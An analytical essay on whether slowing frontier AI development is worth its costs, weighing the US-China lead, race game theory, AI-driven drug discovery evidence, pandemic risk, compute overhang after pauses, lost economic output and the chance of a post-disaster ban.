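In December 2026 ChinaTalk put Chinese models six to seven months behind the American frontier. That figure rests mainly on Epoch AI's finding that they have trailed by an average of about seven months, judging by public release dates. ChinaTalk would add about two months because American companies often keep their best models internal, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* reports that a joint assessment by the US and British governments put the Chinese model Kimi K3 about six months behind in hacking skill.

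Other measures of the US lead over China look very different. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports an analyst's finding that the best Chinese model scored only 3% below the best American one on the benchmark LiveBench. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that on another index the American leader had 65 points and the Chinese leader 47. Neither gap converts directly into months, because gaining a few points can take a few weeks on one test and a long time on another.

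*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that what matters for pacing is how the gap between American and Chinese models would change if American companies slowed down. Chinese companies benefit from following because they can train models on the outputs of American ones (distillation), copy techniques that others have shown to work, and buy training data cheaply a few months late. ChinaTalk estimates that without these advantages they would be 13 to 14 months behind.

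The estimate builds on work by IFP, which puts the computing power of the top American companies at about 16 times that of the Chinese ones. The past relationship between computing power and capability suggests that this should give the American companies a lead of about 13 months, but Chinese companies close about half of that gap through distillation. Sixteen times is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months to the lead before distillation. If that relationship holds, an American company that gave up half its computing power would lose about three months of its lead.

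The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted completely. A slowdown by the United States alone could therefore gain about a year at most. The group also warns that American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign government spies. If they race to superhuman AI, China might steal it, so a company that slowed down while improving its security could end up with a larger lead.

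Events in late 2026 provide a partial test of these estimates. Anthropic says that new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect from its models by 90–99%, and the US government has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent American chips abroad. If the gap widens towards 13 months, Chinese progress depended heavily on following, and slowing down does less harm than it seems to. If the gap stays at six or seven months, the case for speed gets stronger. Because the two restrictions came at about the same time, the result won't show which of them mattered, and distillers may find ways round the safeguards.

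Even an accurate measure of the lead wouldn't settle the question unless people said how much lead they need. Qian argues that Americans keep finding new reasons to feel behind, such as China's engineers and its electricity. But of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025, and extra electricity can't replace the advanced chips that China lacks.

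China's aims are also unclear. Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers mainly want to use AI throughout industry and public services, and are not trying to build human-level general AI. But Alibaba's chief executive has announced a plan to build superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment.

### Why rivals race, and when they would stop

A shared danger doesn't necessarily stop a race. Suppose two countries can each race towards superintelligence or pause. If both pause, each gets 50. If only one races, it wins a prize of 100 and the other gets nothing. If both race, each has an even chance of the prize, which is worth 50 on average. If one or both race, there is also a 20% chance of a catastrophe that harms both countries equally. The table shows one country's expected result.

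| Cost of the catastrophe | Rival races, you race | Rival races, you pause | Rival pauses, you race | Rival pauses, you pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | −20 | 80 | 50 |
| 400 | −30 | −80 | 20 | 50 |

If the rival races, racing is better by 50 in both rows. You face the danger whether or not you race, so its size doesn't affect the comparison. Tan calls this the cancellation effect and concludes that a disaster short of extinction wouldn't stop the race either, because the prize would still be there.

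When the loss from a catastrophe is 100, racing is better for a country even if its rival pauses, so both countries race. When the loss is 400, as on the right-hand side of the table, a country whose rival pauses does better by pausing too, so neither has a reason to break a joint pause. But with these numbers, a country should pause only if it is more than 62.5% sure that its rival will.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find the same change in a fuller model, where a moratorium can serve a country's own interest if a loss of control would be bad enough. A race is most likely when two countries are nearly level, because cutting corners is most tempting then. A leader that is well ahead may prefer to pause while the other country keeps racing. In their model, a country's own racing can also add to the danger, so the cancellation no longer holds.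 In the example, if a second racer raised the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 30%, pausing would be better even against a racing rival once the catastrophe cost more than 500.

Roussel and colleagues concede that the conditions for a moratorium currently seem limited, but argue that they are improving because experts and the public are more worried. They cite polling in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. Public opinion also isn't the same as a government's judgement of its own interests.

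Whether rivals can see each other stop also matters. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that profit from getting ahead but raise the risk of a disaster that would end both. If each sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational, they stop at a definite point. If news of a stop travels slowly, both may race until disaster strikes. The same happens if each thinks its rival is too likely to be reckless, and at middling levels of trust either outcome is possible. Faster detection can make things worse at first, because each company may wait to see the other stop before stopping itself.

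These models suggest two ways to measure the problem. Governments could test verification methods to find out how long it takes to detect that a company has secretly restarted training. They could also estimate how much the winner would gain. In the table's example, if the winner had to give the loser a quarter of the prize, the advantage of racing when the rival also races would fall from 50 to 25. Tan recommends sharing the prize and making developers liable for unsafe deployment, so that they alone bear part of the cost. Liability is easier to impose on a company than on a foreign government.

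### Deaths that advanced AI might prevent

Bostrom's 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year. The additional deaths from delaying advanced AI by a year would equal that number times the share of deaths AI would eventually prevent, times the fraction of a year by which its medicines would arrive later. If advanced AI would prevent a fifth of deaths and its medicines came six months later, there would be about 6 million additional deaths. If it would prevent 2% and the medicines came three months later, there would be about 300,000. Nobody has measured either the share or the fraction, but recent drug trials provide some evidence.

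If a cure arrives in 2041 instead of 2040, the people it would have saved in 2040 die, however long development and approval took. But if many promising drugs are already waiting for trials, finding more of them sooner may not bring cures forward by much.

AI seems to speed up the early steps of drug development. *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) describes how AI chose both the biological target and the molecule for a drug to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal lung disease. Getting from the target to a candidate ready for preclinical testing took 18 months, compared with three or four years by older methods. The whole process usually takes 10 to 15 years, of which clinical trials take a median of 8.3, according to *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*. Saving two years at the start shortens it by at most a fifth. But *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report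 Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that development times across the industry lengthened in 2025, partly because companies had trouble enrolling patients.

Success rates matter more than speed, because most drugs fail. Phase I trials mainly test whether a drug is safe, and Phase II trials test whether it seems to work. In a small sample, Roland found that AI-enabled drugs from small companies passed Phase I 75% of the time, well above the rate for similar drugs developed without AI, but did no better in Phase II. One possible explanation, from *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, is that AI has become good at designing well-behaved molecules but not at predicting whether acting on a given target will help patients. Critics quoted in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* point out that most AI drugs address well-understood biology, so even the Phase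 I advantage may partly reflect the choice of projects.

Estimates of Phase II success in AI drug development fall on both sides of the industry-wide rate. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* cites an early study in which 4 of 10 AI-discovered drugs had succeeded, but with so few drugs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives 45% for companies built around AI, against 29% for the whole industry. Heffernan's commentary for investors, *AI is finding drugs faster*, attributes a 45% figure to a study of 46 programmes, roughly half of them still running, and cites a rate of 19.5% from a larger count of 129 drugs.

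Of 100 drugs that enter Phase I, about 8 are eventually approved. If AI raised the Phase I success rate from 52%, the industry average that Heffernan gives, to 75% and changed nothing else, about 11 would be approved. If it also raised the Phase II success rate from 29% to 40%, about 16 would be approved. Doubling the number of approved drugs would save many lives, but it would fall far short of preventing nearly all deaths.

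As of October 2026, no AI-discovered drug had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). What counts as AI-discovered is disputed, since in September the FDA approved a cancer drug from a company that uses machine learning alongside other methods. Rentosertib, an AI-discovered lung drug, improved patients' lung capacity in an early trial of 71 people and began Phase III in September. The Phase III trial will involve 320 patients and run until about the end of 2029, according to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026). The lead investigator expects approval to take three or four years if all goes well, according to an announcement by the drug's maker, Insilico Medicine (2026).

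All this evidence comes from today's AI, and a superintelligence might find cures that today's models can't, or design much faster trials. But it would have to overcome the lack of good computer models of patients. Scientists have good models of atoms and proteins but not of patients, the Nobel-winning chemist Michael Levitt said at BioShanghai Week, according to City News Service. Developers could test for progress on this now by having an AI model make a sealed prediction before each Phase II trial of whether the drug will work. Researchers could then compare the model's record with that of human experts. Better predictions would strengthen the case for speed years before the drugs reached patients. A higher Phase II success rate would strengthen it too, but researchers would need about 140 completed Phase II programmes to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 29% to 40%.

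The case for large gambles in Bostrom's models depends on medical gains, so evidence of this kind should change the break-even risk more than most arguments about AI do. Weak results would lower the number of deaths that could be attributed to delaying AI, though not the number of people who die each day.

### Pandemics and wars

Delay leaves the world exposed for longer to dangers that a safe superintelligence might remove. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, examined this in an early analysis of "differential technological development", which means speeding up some technologies relative to others to reduce risk. The analysis used a 2008 conference survey in which the median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%, including 5 percentage points from advanced AI.

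The analysis spread the 14 points of extinction risk from other causes evenly over the years from 2015 to 2100 and assumed that safe advanced AI would remove that risk. Each year of earlier arrival then cuts it by about 0.16 points. Hurrying by a year therefore lowers the total risk of extinction only if it raises the risk from AI by less than about 3.3% of its value, which would take it from 5% to 5.16%. If 20 more years of research would halve the danger from AI, each year of research would lower it by only 0.125 points on average, so going faster would be slightly safer.

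Open Philanthropy concluded that the net effect of faster AI on extinction risk was unclear. The author had little confidence in the survey and listed many simplifications, including the assumption that AI would remove the other risks completely. If AI removed only half of them, hurrying would be worthwhile only if it raised the danger from AI by less than about 1.6%. That lower threshold also applies if the risk from AI is put at 10% and the other figures stay the same. The answer therefore depends on how productive safety research is, and even modest progress would be enough to favour waiting.

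AI may help someone cause a pandemic before it is powerful enough to protect people from one, and several companies couldn't rule out this danger in 2025. The evidence from drug trials is relevant here too, because a new drug normally needs years of testing, while an attacker doesn't need a regulator's approval. Experiments that compare novices with and without AI could measure how much it helps attackers, and timed exercises could show how much faster laboratories identify and treat a new virus with its help. The case for speed is stronger if defence improves faster than attack.

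The evidence about war is even thinner. Some of the researchers whose work Roussel and colleagues build on argue that the race itself makes a war between great powers more likely. Open Philanthropy mentioned the opposite possibility, that AI built in a peaceful period might be safer than AI built in a tense one. Anyone who uses that possibility to argue for moving quickly now has to explain why they expect relations between the powers to get worse.

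### Does progress pile up during a pause?

If chips and ideas accumulate while development stops, AI capabilities could jump when the pause ends. The AI Futures Project calls idle computing power "dry tinder" because it could cause very fast progress if an international agreement broke down. Companies could also prepare training data during the pause, and engineers would keep finding ways to run models more cheaply.

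Two estimates already discussed give a rough idea of the size of the jump. In Gan's model, a company's computing power quadruples during a one-year pause. At IFP's rate of just over three months of progress per doubling, that would add about six and a half months. The pause would then delay dangerous systems by a little over five months, and half a year's progress would arrive almost at once. This is only an illustration, since it combines a modelling assumption with an estimate of some companies' lead over others.

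Ideas accumulate less predictably. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how quickly others can follow once someone shows that something is possible. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, within seven months of its release. But someone had to make the original discovery first, and a pause on large experiments would prevent some discoveries.

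A jump is avoidable if the pause ends gradually. Gan's company resumes development at its old speed despite its extra computing power, and a regulator could require this. The AI Futures Project would also make companies use most of their computing power to serve customers, which leaves less of it idle but doesn't reduce the number of chips they own. A long pause might also discourage companies from buying as many chips.

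The pauses of 2026 were too short to show much, but longer ones could test whether capabilities jump when a pause ends. Assessors would record the trend in the capabilities of a company's models before the pause and check whether its models return to that trend afterwards. If they return within weeks, the pause has gained little time and has made progress more abrupt. If they stay behind by the length of the pause, the worry about jumps is misplaced.

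### Lost output

The economic cost of delay depends on what AI would have added to the economy in the meantime. According to Todd, AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far. A technology can also improve one step of a process without speeding up the whole, as in the drug industry. AI-enabled drugs from small companies did better in Phase I, but Roland found that success rates across the industry hadn't changed and that development took longer.

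Money spent on AI is a poor measure of output. Investment and licensing deals in AI drug discovery reached $46 billion in the first half of 2026, according to PYMNTS, but their value depends mostly on drugs that may never succeed. Singh notes that in several partnerships announced at more than $5 billion, the buyers paid only 2% up front.

Pacing also lets people keep the AI they already have. Under the AI Futures Project's main proposal, companies would have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers. The loss from delay is then what newer models would have done beyond what existing ones can do. Businesses that have barely begun to use existing models could still gain from them. ChinaTalk expects the American companies to lose revenue, but doubts that all of it would go to their Chinese rivals.

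The loss from delay depends on whether advanced AI would raise output once or permanently raise its growth rate. If it would raise output once by 10%, a year's delay costs 10% of one year's output. If it would raise annual growth from 2% to 10%, a year's delay leaves output about 7% lower in every later year. Economists can't yet tell which is more likely, because a permanent rise in growth would show up only as a lasting acceleration. Productivity that keeps growing faster in the firms and countries that use AI most would be evidence of such a rise, especially if those firms weren't already growing faster.

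### When speed causes the delay

Delay causes all these losses only if building at full speed would bring the benefits sooner. It might not, if a disaster led governments to ban AI for many years. If such a ban would last 20 years, a one-year slowdown would bring the benefits sooner on average if it cut the chance of a ban by more than 5 percentage points. For example, cutting the chance from 10% to 4% would save 1.2 years of expected delay, while the slowdown would add one year.

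Some evidence suggests that a backlash is possible. IFP worries about crude measures after an alarming event, and many people already want superintelligence withheld until it is safe. But polls don't show what governments would do. If Tan is right that rivals keep racing after a disaster, there would be no long ban, and the disaster would only add to the harm. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 led to short pauses and a political dispute but no ban, though the damage was small.

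Researchers could make a better estimate by listing serious accidents involving aircraft, medicines, reactors and other technologies, and recording how long each one delayed later use. They would have to include accidents that had no lasting effect, since people mostly remember those that changed an industry. Even a good list would be little help in assessing a catastrophe that nobody survived, because the benefits would then never arrive.
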